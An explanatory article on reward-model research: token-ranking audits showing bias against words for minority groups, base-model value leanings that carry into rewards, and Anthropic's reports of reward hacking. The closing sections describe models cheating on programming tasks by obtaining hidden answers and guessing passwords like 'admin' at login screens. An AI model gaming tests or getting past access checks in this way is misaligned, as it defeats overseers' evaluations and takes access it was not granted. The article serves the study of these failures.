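Companies rarely release the reward models behind their products, but academic groups and smaller developers publish many of their own. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examined ten of these, nearly all from the top 20 of the RewardBench leaderboard. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a fragment of text, and each vocabulary contained about 128,000 or 256,000 of them. The models' average scores ranged from −30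 to 17, so the paper compared their rankings of the tokens instead of the raw scores.

Two models from the same developer gave different rankings. One put variations of "love" and "wonder" near the top and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The other ranked "freedom" highly, and its lowest-ranked tokens were mostly fragments of computer code. Both placed words for minority groups, such as "blacks" or "homosexuals", among their lowest. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear mostly in rejected responses in the training data, so the models learned to penalise the words themselves.

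The human ranking came from a website where visitors had made 1.8 million comparisons between about 7,500 people, things and concepts. The ten models' rankings had an average correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.29 with the human ranking and 0.55 with one another. The correlation with the human ranking was lower among the 100 items that people ranked lowest (0.08) than among the 100 they ranked highest (0.19). One model ranked "Sports bra" first. "Black people" came roughly 200th in the human ranking and about 6,600th in the average model ranking.

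Some disagreement is expected, because the visitors saw pictures and were asked which item they ranked higher, not which was the better answer to a question. They were also unlikely to be typical of the public. Single words are very unlike the long responses the models were trained on, so the audit mostly shows how the models extrapolate. That matters for training, but it doesn't show that a chatbot trained on these rewards would disparage anyone.

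### Values inherited from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model further on preferences. In Christian and colleagues' audit, more common words tended to score higher, though the effect was weaker in some tests after the researchers controlled for how positive the words were. A language model learns how common words are before it is trained on preferences, so the researchers suspected that some of this earlier learning affects the reward.

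Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, followed this up with the same ten reward models, all built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used 54 versions of the question and a list of words that psychologists associate with either individual achievement ("success", "skills") or relationships ("friends", "love"). When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked achievement words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked relationship words higher. The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the original language models gave to these words, before any preference training.

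Published reward models differ in many ways, so the researchers also trained their own from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical preference data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed at first, then stabilised about a third of the way through training without closing. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data reduced the gap, but it took about 100,000 pairs to largely remove it. Even that amount did not close the gap between either model and a third one built on Qwen.

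Another developer's Llama- and Gemma-based reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. The developer's training method was meant to preserve the original model's ability to write text, and it may also have preserved that model's leanings. Christian and colleagues note that establishing this would take more targeted experiments.

Their results are good evidence that the base model affects the reward, but weaker evidence about chatbots, because the researchers inferred the effect on behaviour from the highest-scoring words and did not train a policy on any of the rewards. If the leaning carries over, an ensemble of reward models built on one base would share it.

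### Learned scores, rubrics and programmed tests

Preference rewards are now one of several parts of training, as they already were for GPT-4o. The Tulu 3 and OLMo models learn first from example answers, then from preferences, and finally from rewards that a program can check, such as whether a maths answer is right. Their developers publish intermediate versions, and Wang and colleagues compared the versions from each stage for three of these models. The share of answers with formatting such as lists rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during the preference stage and stayed flat during the last one. The preference stage used direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model to exploit. The rise does not prove overoptimisation, because the stages also used different data and people may like some formatting.

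The largest laboratories disclose less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, says that crowd workers help to improve the company's models through "preference selection". Its training summary does not explain whether their choices train a reward model, or how much weight such a reward would have. Anthropic does say that it uses language models and fixed programs as graders in reinforcement learning. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in the training summary for the next version in November.

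Anthropic reports more about exploits, but mostly on tasks that a system can complete or fail, such as writing software or operating a computer. Cheating on these tasks differs from exploiting a learned preference score. A flattering answer scores well because the reward model overrates it, and better comparisons might correct the error. A policy that finds the hidden answers to a programming test passes because the test checks only the result. More comparisons would not help, so the developer has to block access to the answers or change the test. Under the classification in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, flattery exploits a surface feature of the response, while rewriting a test exploits the environment. Written rubrics applied by a language model fall between the two, since the criteria are explicit but a policy can still exploit the model's errors in applying them.

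Cheating is also easier to count, because it usually involves an identifiable forbidden act. Anthropic had another model search the training records for attempts to obtain answers from outside the task. On a large group of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of its attempts, compared with 0.12–0.44% for earlier models. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were far more common. On the tasks shared with other recent models, the search flagged 20–28% of episodes for each model. These figures depend on what the searching model can recognise, and they don't measure how often a preference reward overrates an answer.

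Anthropic could not always isolate the cause of a model's behaviour, even with full access to its training records. Some of its computer-use tasks began at a login screen but gave the model no password, and training rewarded guesses such as "admin". Anthropic then tested its models on login screens in new tasks, and every model it had released guessed passwords every time. It concluded that the guessing had carried over from training. But it reported no comparison with a model trained without the faulty tasks, and a model that has to get past a login screen might guess even without that training.

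Anthropic then checked all its computer-use tasks and found that about half either rewarded cheating or left an easy way to cheat. It removed those tasks from future training until it could improve them. Its earlier checks had missed the problems partly because the older models used to test the tasks were not capable enough to find some of the exploits.
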